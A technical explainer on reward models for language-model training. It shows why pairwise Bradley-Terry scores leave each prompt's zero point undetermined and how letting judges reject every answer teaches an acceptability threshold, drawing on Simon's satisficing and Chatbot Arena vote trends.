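# Acceptability thresholds in reward models: telling answers that are good enough from answers that are merely better

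## How do reward models score answers, and what do the scores leave open?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, an estimate of how people would judge that answer. Developers use reward models to train language models and to choose among answers that a language model has already written. Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. These records do not show whether either answer is acceptable, which a system needs to know when it must decide whether to send an answer at all.

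The missing quantity is the acceptability threshold, the quality an answer must reach for a given judge to accept it on a given prompt. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, proposed teaching a reward model this threshold by letting people reject every answer on offer. This new data is needed because the usual data and training formula cannot determine the threshold.

### From comparisons to scores

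Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that her headphones stopped working after five weeks and asks for her money back. The language model behind the chatbot, here called the generator, produces text with some randomness, so it can write many different answers to the same prompt. One answer only links to the refund policy. Another gives the shop's 30-day limit for refunds but leaves out what happens with a faulty product. Under best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N answers (say, sixteen), the reward model scores each one, and the customer receives the highest-scoring answer.

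In *Lecture 8* of his course on learning from human feedback, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains reward models on pairs of answers, with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", although there are other formats, including one-to-five ratings and thumbs up or down. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, remarks that a rater may be unsure whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

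The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these choices to scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Now write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, positive or negative. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ this gives

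$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 becomes 0.5, a gap of 2 becomes 0.88, and a gap of −2 becomes 0.12. The formula can also convert a probability back into a score gap. If people prefer the first answer with probability 0.88, the odds in its favour are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. So the score gap is the log-odds that a judge prefers the first answer to the second.

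Training adjusts the network until its predicted preferences fit the recorded ones. For a pair in which the person chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

and the training procedure minimises the average of this over all pairs. If the network gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen answer 2 ahead, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it puts the chosen answer 2 behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Zhao describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is exact.

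The derivative of this loss with respect to the winner's score is $-(1-\sigma(\text{gap}))$, and its derivative with respect to the loser's score is $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. Each pair therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by equal amounts, so the loss doesn't push their average in either direction.

### A shift that comparisons cannot reveal

Take any trained reward model and add to its scores an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two answers to the same prompt,

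$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The added amount cancels, so it could be +40 on the headphones prompt and −7 on the next one without changing any predicted preference or the loss. Further comparisons of this kind therefore cannot favour $r$ over $r'$, however many are collected. Zhao proves this and concludes that the zero of the score is "arbitrary for each prompt".

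The usual checks on a reward model also fail to detect a constant added to all of a prompt's scores. As *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out, this shift changes neither the winner of best-of-N sampling nor the model's accuracy on pairs, and benchmarks such as RewardBench compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model could rank every such pair correctly whatever constant it adds for each prompt.

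To see what this means for acceptability, suppose the true quality of an answer could be measured in the same units as the scores, with zero at the acceptability threshold. Prompt A is the request about the broken headphones. The bare link to the refund policy is 3 units below the threshold and the answer about the 30-day limit is 1 unit below, so neither is fit to send. Prompt B is from a customer asking where to find his order number. One answer says it is in the confirmation email and is 1 unit above the threshold. Another also explains how to find it on the account page and is 3 units above.

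The gap is 2 on both prompts. If a hundred people compared the two answers to prompt A, about 88 of them would choose the better one, and a hundred people comparing the answers to prompt B would split in the same way. The comparison labels from a prompt where everything is bad therefore look identical to those from a prompt where everything is good. Here are three sets of scores that fit these labels equally well:

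| | A, worse answer | A, better answer | B, worse answer | B, better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance from threshold | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Scores with $c(A)=0$, $c(B)=0$ | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Scores with $c(A)=3$, $c(B)=-1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Scores with $c(A)=8$, $c(B)=-5$ | 5 | 7 | −4 | −2 |

With the first set of scores, a cut-off at zero would separate the good answers from the bad ones. With the second, any cut-off treats the two prompts alike. With the third, any cut-off low enough to accept either good answer to prompt B also accepts both bad answers to prompt A. The loss is the same for all three sets, so training does not favor the first.

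Best-of-N sampling gives the headphones customer the answer about the 30-day limit whichever set of scores the network has learned. Rho and Lee call this returning the least bad option. In their example, a chatbot gives a customer an unhelpful answer that complies with company policy when it should have passed the query to a human agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probability meaning of its own, and that using it for safety gating or routing requests requires an extra calibration layer. Fitting that layer to mark acceptable answers requires labels of acceptability, because more comparisons between answers to the same prompt would still not determine the offset.

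### What the comparisons do determine

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examined what a set of comparisons contains without assuming that hidden scores exist. For each prompt and each pair of answers that appear together, it contains one probability, which is how often the first answer beats the second. Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to these probabilities by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), with frequent pairs counting for more.

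They also showed when the fit can be exact. It is exact if, for each prompt, the process that produces the data draws the chosen answer and the rejected answer independently of each other. In that case a suitable score for an answer is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

the logarithm of how common the answer is among the winners on that prompt, divided by how common it is among the losers. This score has a natural-looking zero, at the point where an answer wins as often as it loses. But the zero describes the competition and not the standard. If the two answers in the example are mirror images in how often they win and lose, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, on prompt A exactly as on prompt B. The answer about the 30-day limit would have a positive score while lying below the threshold.

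More data does not change this. Pukdee and colleagues proved bounds on how quickly the learned scores approach a target, and found that learning is faster when the gaps between answers are wide and the comparisons link the answers well. But they measure error as the variation among answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt counts as zero error. The bounds are therefore useful for getting the order of the answers right, but they don't cover the level of the scores.

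Real choices rarely follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which makes the gaps between scores less trustworthy. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies judges with limited attention and finds that the fitted reward depends on which pairs people compared, and how often, as much as on what they value. In some cases, the fit ranks an answer above one that people would prefer after careful deliberation. To get a unique solution, the analysis requires all scores to sum to zero. This convention places zero at the average of the items being compared.

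Another difficulty is that the gap between two scores measures how reliably people agree on which answer is better, not how much better it is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare an improvement that removes an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same large gap. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm using only such comparisons can pick the best language model for every possible set of preferences. This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that any particular system picks badly.

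Their remedy was to ask people how much they would pay to move from one answer to the other, which makes improvements on different prompts comparable. It does not set a zero point, because their training formula also fits differences between two answers to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss. A customer might pay five dollars to move from a useless answer to one that is slightly less useless but still not good enough.

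*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that nothing in the theory restricts people to comparing answers to the same prompt, and argues that mixing prompts can improve label quality because the two answers then tend to differ more. When a judge compares answers to prompts A and B, the predicted preference contains $c(A)-c(B)$, which no longer cancels. Enough of these comparisons would put all prompts on one scale. However, the same constant could still be added to every score, so the scale would not show which scores are acceptable. These comparisons are also odd to ask of a judge, who must decide, for example, whether a poor answer about headphones is worse than a decent one about an order number.

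### Scores from trained networks

The loss allows the third row of scores in the table, but a practitioner could fairly object that real reward models do not behave that way. They are networks trained on a great deal of text, and they tend to give low scores to answers that ignore the question, whatever the prompt.

The evidence partly supports the objection. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code. For each prompt, they drew 32 answers from each of five generators and averaged the scores. They then tried to predict this average from the prompt alone with a simple linear model, which should have failed if the offsets were random from prompt to prompt. For one reward model, the linear model explained between 46 and 59 percent of the variation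 on unseen prompts, depending on the generator. All three reward models they tested were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

However, an average score can be predictable without being meaningful. A reward model that added 5 to the scores on every coding prompt would be very predictable, but the addition would not make it any better. Some of the predictability did come from differences between kinds of prompt, since the explained share fell to between 19 and 34 percent within mathematics alone. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable generator, with good results, but that decision compares generators on the same prompt, so the offset cancels again.

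Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a more direct test by checking scores against human ratings across prompts. They pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the whole pool, and the researchers kept each model's top 30 percent. A random selection would have averaged a rating of 2.83, and a selection based on the human ratings themselves would have averaged 3.73. The six models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. Three of the models had learned from pairs alone, and their reported shortfalls imply averages of about 3.20 to 3.27, well above chance. A model that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained on signs of user satisfaction instead of pairs reached 3.24, no better than the rest. The average score on a prompt also correlated with its average human rating, at 0.40 to 0.58.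 Subtracting each prompt's average score over a set of reference answers, which removes the prompt-level part of the scores, made the selection worse for all six models.

The scores therefore carry information across prompts, although the loss does not require it. Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they label speculation. First, reward models start out as pretrained language models and are then trained on many prompts with only a few answers each, which may bias them towards a single scale for all prompts. Second, some answers, such as refusals, may lose so regularly that the network learns to score them low everywhere. Both explanations are consistent with the arithmetic above. The loss does not directly constrain a prompt's average score, but all prompts share the same weights, so training on one pair changes the scores on every other prompt.

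That makes the shared scale a by-product of the network and the data mix, so a developer cannot rely on it as they could if the loss enforced it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the effect of enforcing it by training matched networks on the same HelpSteer data, with and without a loss term that ties a prompt's average score to its average rating. At the larger of two network sizes, the networks without the term were slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt (76.1 percent of pairs against 75.3), but they selected answers that annotators had rated 0.118 points lower. The difference is modest but went the same way in all five pairs of training runs. On pairs from a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss trailed the version with correct averages by 0.180 points.

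HelpSteer2 also shows that the level of a reward model's scores can differ greatly from human judgement. The average human rating there hardly changes from one prompt to another, but differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in scores across the six reward models.

A threshold has to keep its meaning when the prompts change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer prompts. It kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, which is tolerable, but for five of the six models it kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2. Part of that jump may be legitimate, because the two datasets differ in where their answers came from and who rated them. They fitted a second cut-off to limit the share of answers rated below 2. That share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models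 but moved further for the other two. A developer could not have identified those two from accuracy on pairs alone.

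## What does "good enough" mean, and does the standard stay the same?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose their cut-offs themselves, but an acceptability threshold comes from the person who judges the answer. Let $q_j(x,y)$ be the quality that judge $j$ sees in answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $C_j(x)$ be the quality this judge requires on that prompt. The answer is acceptable to the judge when

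$$q_j(x,y) \ge C_j(x).$$

The threshold depends on the prompt and the judge, but a given judge applies the same threshold to every answer to the same prompt. For example, a shopper who wants to know roughly how refunds work and a lawyer preparing a claim could agree on how good an answer is and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

Rho and Lee use a simpler version, with one threshold $C(x)$ per prompt, and treat variation between judges as random noise. They subtract this threshold from the answer's quality to get an anchored reward, a score whose zero has a fixed meaning. A positive score means judges, on average, would rather accept the answer than reject it.

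For a judge who sees two answers at once, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, propose a simple rule. The judge rejects both answers if the better one falls below the threshold $r$, and otherwise picks the better one:

$$\text{reject both} \iff \max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

This judge rejects both answers to the headphones prompt, which lie 3 units and 1 unit below her threshold. On the order-number prompt, where the answers lie 1 unit and 3 units above it, she picks the longer one. She would still pick it if her threshold rose by 2 units. If the threshold rose by 4, she would reject both answers, even though the answers and her ranking of them would be the same.

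### Satisficing

In the standard economic theory of the 1950s, a decision-maker knows every option, works out the consequences of each and picks the one with the highest payoff. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people did these calculations in choices of any complexity. He suggested a payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In his example, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory.

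One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon's first reply was that the seller may not have both offers at the same time. Offers can arrive one at a time or in small batches, and he may have to answer each batch before the next one comes. He then takes the highest offer in the batch if it exceeds his acceptance price. The judge with two answers follows the same rule.

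Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice" that he introduced in 1956. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he described it as searching until an option meets the decision-maker's aspiration level, then choosing that option.

A psychologist would place the seller's boundary at that aspiration level, while an economist would place it at the price where the seller is indifferent between selling the house and keeping it. Rho and Lee use the economist's definition, since their threshold is the value a judge puts on rejecting every answer. The threshold therefore depends on what happens after a rejection. A customer who can reach a human agent within a minute loses little by turning down a mediocre answer from the chatbot, while a customer with nowhere else to go may accept it.

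Simon also worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers. On any day, it equals the price he can expect if he waits and chooses well from then on. If waiting would bring him $15,000 on average, he should accept $15,500 today. Few sellers know those probabilities, and Simon thought that most would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until an offer was good enough.

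The search can fail because a satisfactory option may not exist. Simon's answer was that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. Falling aspirations help a man who has to sell his house eventually, but they would be a bad feature in a chatbot. On a hard prompt, where the generator rarely produces an acceptable answer, a threshold that fell after every failure would eventually let through the bare link to the refund policy.

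### Acceptable, correct, safe and likely

Acceptability is easy to confuse with other properties of an answer. Suppose someone asks for the melting point of gold, which is about 1,064 degrees Celsius, and fifteen of the generator's sixteen answers are 1,084, the melting point of copper. The generator's confidence, measured by how often it repeats an answer, is very high even though the answer is wrong. A judge who doesn't know the figure may well accept 1,084, so recorded acceptance doesn't prove that an answer is correct. "Around 1,000" is roughly true and would satisfy a curious child, but a goldsmith setting a furnace needs a more precise answer. None of these answers breaks a safety rule, so a safety check wouldn't show which are acceptable.

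Suppose a woman asks for a short poem for her father's seventieth birthday. There is no single correct poem. The generator can write sixteen different ones, each extremely improbable as an exact string of words, but that does not affect whether she would read one aloud. Rho and Lee expect a precise factual question to have a much higher threshold than a creative prompt, where people tolerate minor errors. This is plausible for factual slips, but they assume it without testing it. The daughter may forgive a wrong date and still reject five competent poems because none of them sounds like her father.

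In the third prompt, a customer asks which form she needs for the shop's 90-day refund, but the shop's limit is 30 days. An answer that names a form does what she asked but misleads her. "I can't help with that" contains nothing false or dangerous, but it doesn't help her. A good answer corrects the false premise and then explains what she can do about a faulty product. If only one of the sixteen answers does this, the second-best answer is still unacceptable, even though it ranks above fourteen others.

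The customer might reject the good answer because she believes the 90-day figure and doesn't like being corrected, while an annotator with the shop's policy at hand would accept it. Whoever collects the labels therefore has to decide whose threshold the reward model should learn. For questions of fact, the annotator's is the safer choice.

### Expectations

Simon's moving aspirations raise the possibility that human judges also change their standards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe how this could happen. They looked at how robots can learn from many kinds of human behaviour, including simple reward and punishment. Citing earlier experiments, they note that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat the verdict as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected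 it to do. For an answer $y$ and an expected answer $y_{\text{exp}}$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{exp}})\,]\big),$$

where $\beta$ is larger when the person's choices follow the reward more closely. With $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that one of the two answers exists only in the judge's mind. The reward of that imagined answer acts as the threshold. An answer 1 unit better than expected wins approval 73 percent of the time. If the person comes to expect answers 2 units better than before, the same answer wins approval only 27 percent of the time.

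### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues looked for such a change on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues analysed a log covering 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024.

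To keep the models constant, Chen and colleagues used only the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of frozen models, meaning versions that should not change. Of these 106 models, vendors had published 33 as fixed, dated versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, and 73 had publicly released weights. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, because the model behind the name could change at any time.

They then fitted a regression to the votes:

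$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + b \cdot \text{months since May 2023} + \text{error}.$$

Each pair of models has its own constant $\alpha_{\text{pair}}$, because two weak models get more rejections than two strong ones every month. The slope $b$ therefore reflects only how votes on the same two models change over time.

The rejection rate rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average of 17.1 percent. In the 2024 votes alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Chen and colleagues also made a comparison without a regression, using the 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes went up for every pair, and the average rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones on average, so the increase was roughly 1.5 points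 a month.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size over a full year. Voters cast 92 percent of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair of models that people had compared for only about two months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping periods. For the few pairs with at least six months of votes, mostly older open models, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Chen and colleagues' annual rate of about 21 points may therefore be too high for a pair that stays on the site all year.

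Rejections rose in 2024, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. When voters picked a winner between two models of different strength, they picked the stronger one about two-thirds of the time, and that share changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points in the first months of the log, when the site had few votes on a small set of models, before levelling off from December 2023. The evidence that acceptance changed separately from ranking is therefore clear for 2024 but weaker for 2023.

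As the share of rejections rose, the share of votes for a winner fell and the share of ties hardly changed. This is slightly odd, because a higher threshold should also turn some ties between mediocre answers into rejections. If ties had shrunk in proportion to the other votes, their share would have fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a month. The measured change was −0.09 points with a standard error of 0.22, so the data don't rule out a fall of that size.

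Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. A model from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes over all models was 19.4 percent in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, so the rejection rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

### The same voters, or different ones?

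This trend could come from a change in who was voting, if enthusiasts voted first and sceptics arrived later. Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual voters. Among the 24,508 who voted over at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The strictest comparison, between votes by the same voter on the same pair of models more than a month apart, gave a rise of 2.30 points a month. Its standard error was larger, at 0.68, because only 11,642 votes qualified.

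"The same voter" here means the same network address, which the log stores in scrambled form. A household, an office or a university can share one address, so some of these voters are really several people.

Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. The chance that this vote rejected both answers from a given pair was 1.25 percentage points higher for each later month of arrival. These voters had no earlier votes in the log, so they probably formed their standards by using AI elsewhere, although later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people.

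The rating of the better model in a voter's previous comparison had no clear effect on how harshly they voted next. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter's votes with one another, voters were very slightly more lenient after seeing a stronger model. This fits an expectation that builds up over months better than a brief contrast with the last answer. But it doesn't prove that better models caused the change. The average rating of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so these data are not enough to separate the effect of the models' progress from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

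### Prompts, servers and the website

Harder prompts, a change in how companies ran the models, or a redesign of the voting page could also have raised the rejection rate. Chen and colleagues ran 28 versions of the analysis, and the rise was positive in all of them and statistically significant in all but one. These are the most informative:

| Votes or method used | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Standard error |
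|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Prompts that recur often | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Dated versions with stable answer length | 0.97 | 0.17 |
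| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 | 0.31 |

A change in the prompts is the hardest explanation to exclude, because the log contains only labels, not the text of prompts or answers. The labels include the language, whether the prompt involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned afterwards, using the same criteria for every month. Adjusting for these labels barely reduces the trend, but they explain only about 2 percent of the variation in votes on the same pair.

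Chen and colleagues calculated that, under a conventional assumption, unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to remove the trend. But if a complete description of the prompts could explain 23 percent of the variation, unmeasured features that mattered only as much as the measured ones would be enough. Nobody can tell from the log how much a complete description would explain. The prompts that recur often come closest to holding the questions fixed, but the estimate for those prompts is too imprecise to provide much evidence.

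A company can also run an unchanged model differently, for instance with new hidden instructions or a new limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes using the length of every answer, which the log records. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked had stable lengths. Answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B grew by about 6 percent a month, although its weights were fixed. For the models with stable lengths, the rise in rejections is smaller, at 1.16 points a month, or 0.97 for dated versions alone. These groups cover different models and months, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of running models differently. But it is a reason to treat 1 point a month as the more cautious estimate.

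The voting page is the least likely cause. Programmers changed its code 56 times, and the rejection rate jumped no more at the eleven major changes than at 36 arbitrary dates. The rate did jump in the final week of the log, when traffic surged, but leaving out that week lowers the trend only to 1.56.

Most of the rise therefore probably comes from the judges. Chen and colleagues attribute it to them, but cannot tell whether people raised their thresholds or examined answers more closely. Suppose a voter accepted an answer with an invented quotation in 2023 but rejected it in 2024. Her votes would be the same whether she had started checking quotations, and so saw the answer as worse, or had always noticed the invention but stopped tolerating it, and so raised her threshold.

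Whether people have become more careful or more demanding doesn't matter for predicting votes, since only the difference between quality and threshold affects the outcome. It matters a lot for deciding what to do with old labels. If people have become more careful, many old acceptances were mistakes, but if they have become more demanding, the old acceptances were right at the time.

### Differences between people and prompts

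The Arena votes also give some idea of how acceptance varies among voters at a given time. In the same month and on the same pair of models, voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than voters with fewer. The more experienced voters may have asked harder questions, so part of this gap could come from their prompts rather than stricter standards.

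Voters rejected both answers in 17.2 percent of comparisons on English prompts overall, and in 14.7 percent of those on easy English prompts without follow-up questions. The rate was 11.1 percent for prompts that recur often. Among the seven most common languages, it ranged from 15.4 percent for Spanish to 19.0 percent for Russian.

Rejection rates depend on both people's standards and the quality of the answers, so these differences don't show that thresholds differ. Russian speakers may have higher standards, or the models may write worse Russian. Separating the two would require answers of known quality in both languages. Rho and Lee's comparison of factual and creative prompts has the same problem, because a lower rejection rate for poems could mean that people are lenient about poems or that models write them well.

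### Re-anchoring old verdicts

The drift can be measured because it affected almost all the models together. Chen and colleagues looked separately at each of the 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For 17 of them, rejections on the model's own pairs rose significantly, so a company tracking only one of those 17 would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

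To correct for this, they estimated how much rejections rose each month across all the frozen pairs that did not include a given model, and subtracted that rise from the model's own figures. If rejections of a model's pairs rose from 15 to 25 percent while rejections of the other pairs rose by 8 points, they would attribute only 2 points to the model. This correction, called re-anchoring, cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise afterwards, and one had a significant fall.

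The correction for each model uses only votes on other pairs, so the result is good evidence that the drift was shared. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because harder prompts would also have affected all models at once. Chen and colleagues note that frozen models still face new prompts and that a set of saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference. They also recommend asking judges two separate questions about every comparison: which answer is better, and whether each one is acceptable.

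The threshold for an acceptable answer changes over time, so a reward model that learns it from old labels learns an old standard. A developer who pools acceptability labels from several years trains the model on a mixture of standards. Comparisons from early 2024 would still have been a fair guide to which model people preferred that August, but they don't show which answers people considered good enough.

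The fourteen pairs allow a rough estimate of how far the zero of an anchored reward could shift. The odds that a voter found at least one answer acceptable fell from about 5.5 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, a drop of 0.5 in log-odds, the unit of the reward scores. If a reward model had learned its zero from the earlier votes, an answer with a score of zero would be acceptable to the earlier judges half the time and to the later judges about 38 percent of the time. This estimate assumes that the shift was the same on every prompt, and averaging over easy and hard prompts tends to make the shift look smaller than it was.

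Whether to correct for the drift depends on what the threshold is for. A developer comparing this year's model with last year's needs a fixed standard, which re-anchoring provides. The shop needs to know what its customers will accept now, so it should have current judges label a sample of saved answers and move the threshold to match. Chen and colleagues advise evaluation platforms to report both measures, because part of the drift may reflect a real change in what people need.

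## How does letting people reject every answer teach the threshold?

Chen and colleagues used "both are bad" votes to measure how standards change. Such votes can also teach a reward model how good an answer must be to be acceptable. HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of pairwise comparisons, already included the label "Neither response is valid", but Rho and Lee point out that its creators removed the comparisons with that label. Rho and Lee keep such rejections and treat each one as the choice of an outside option, an extra alternative that means rejecting every answer. They adapted the idea from discrete-choice models, which economists use to study decisions such as whether to travel by train or car.

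### From noisy judgements to probabilities

A judge sees a prompt $x$ and $J$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_J$. Rejecting them all is option $y_0$. Rho and Lee give every option a utility, a number for how much the judge wants it at that moment:

$$U(x,y_i) = \tilde R(x,y_i) + \epsilon_i.$$

The first part, $\tilde R$, is the same for every judge. The second part, $\epsilon_i$, is noise from whatever makes judgements differ, such as personal taste or inattention. The judge picks the option with the highest utility.

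To get probabilities from these utilities, Rho and Lee assume that each option's noise comes independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. This is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Its main attraction is that it leads to a simple formula. Write $\tilde R_i$ for $\tilde R(x,y_i)$, and suppose option $i$ has noise $t$. It beats option $j$ if $\epsilon_j < t + \tilde R_i - \tilde R_j$. Multiplying these chances over all the other options, then averaging over $t$, gives

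$$\Pr(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_{j=0}^{J}e^{\tilde R_j-\tilde R_i}\Big)\,dt=\frac{e^{\tilde R_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{J}e^{\tilde R_j}}.$$

Economists call this the multinomial logit. With only two answers and no outside option, it is the Bradley-Terry model.

The utility of rejecting everything, apart from noise, is the threshold $C(x)$. Subtracting it from an answer's quality gives the anchored reward $R(x,y_i)=\tilde R(x,y_i)-C(x)$. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{C(x)}$ then gives

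$$\Pr(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R(x,y_j)}},\qquad \Pr(\text{reject all})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the outside option, whose anchored reward is zero and whose exponential is therefore 1.

Training maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all records of the logarithm of the probability of what the judge did. A record in which the judge chose answer $d$ contributes

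$$R(x,y_d)-\log\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R(x,y_j)}\Big),$$

and a rejection contributes only the second term. The number of answers can differ between records, and a record may contain a single answer. The network learns $R$ directly and never estimates $C(x)$ separately, so a low score does not show whether the answer is poor or the standard is high.

Dividing the two probabilities cancels the denominator, which leaves

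$$R(x,y_i)=\log\frac{\Pr(i)}{\Pr(\text{reject all})}.$$

The anchored reward is therefore the log-odds of choosing the answer over rejection. Adding an amount $c(x)$ to every answer's score would change these log-odds by $c(x)$, because the outside option stays at zero. Such a shift can therefore be detected from records with rejections, but not from ordinary comparisons. Subtracting the threshold leaves the ranking of answers to the same prompt unchanged.

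### The two prompts again

Suppose a thousand judges see each pair of answers from the earlier example, which lie at −3 and −1 from the threshold on prompt A and at +1 and +3 on prompt B. The formula predicts these choices:

| | Reject both | Choose the worse answer | Choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, broken headphones | 705 | 35 | 260 |
| Prompt B, order number | 42 | 114 | 844 |

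Among judges who choose an answer, 88 percent pick the better one on each prompt, just as in the forced comparisons. The prompts differ in the probability of rejection (first column), which is 0.71 on prompt A and 0.04 on prompt B.

When judges can reject every answer, scores at the wrong level raise the training loss. Suppose a network gives the two bad answers to prompt A scores of 5 and 7, which fit the pairwise comparisons perfectly. Those scores imply that fewer than one judge in a thousand would reject both answers, so each rejection adds 7.13 to the loss, compared with 0.35 under the correct scores.

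The derivatives show how training corrects the overall level of the scores. When a judge rejects every answer, each score goes down in proportion to the network's current probability that a judge would choose that answer. When a judge chooses an answer, its score is pushed up by more than the others are pushed down combined, and the difference equals the predicted probability of rejection. The pushes balance only when the predicted rejection rate matches the observed one, whereas in Bradley-Terry training the pushes on a pair always cancel.

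In practice, each prompt gets far fewer than a thousand verdicts, and Rho and Lee's experiment on film reviews had only one simulated verdict per prompt. A network trained on such data has to combine verdicts from prompts it treats as similar, and it learns something close to the threshold those prompts share. If lawyers and casual shoppers ask the same question in the same words, the network cannot learn a separate threshold for each group from the text.

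### What a reward of zero means

For an answer that a judge sees alone, the formula becomes

$$\Pr(\text{accept})=\frac{e^{R}}{1+e^{R}}=\sigma(R).$$

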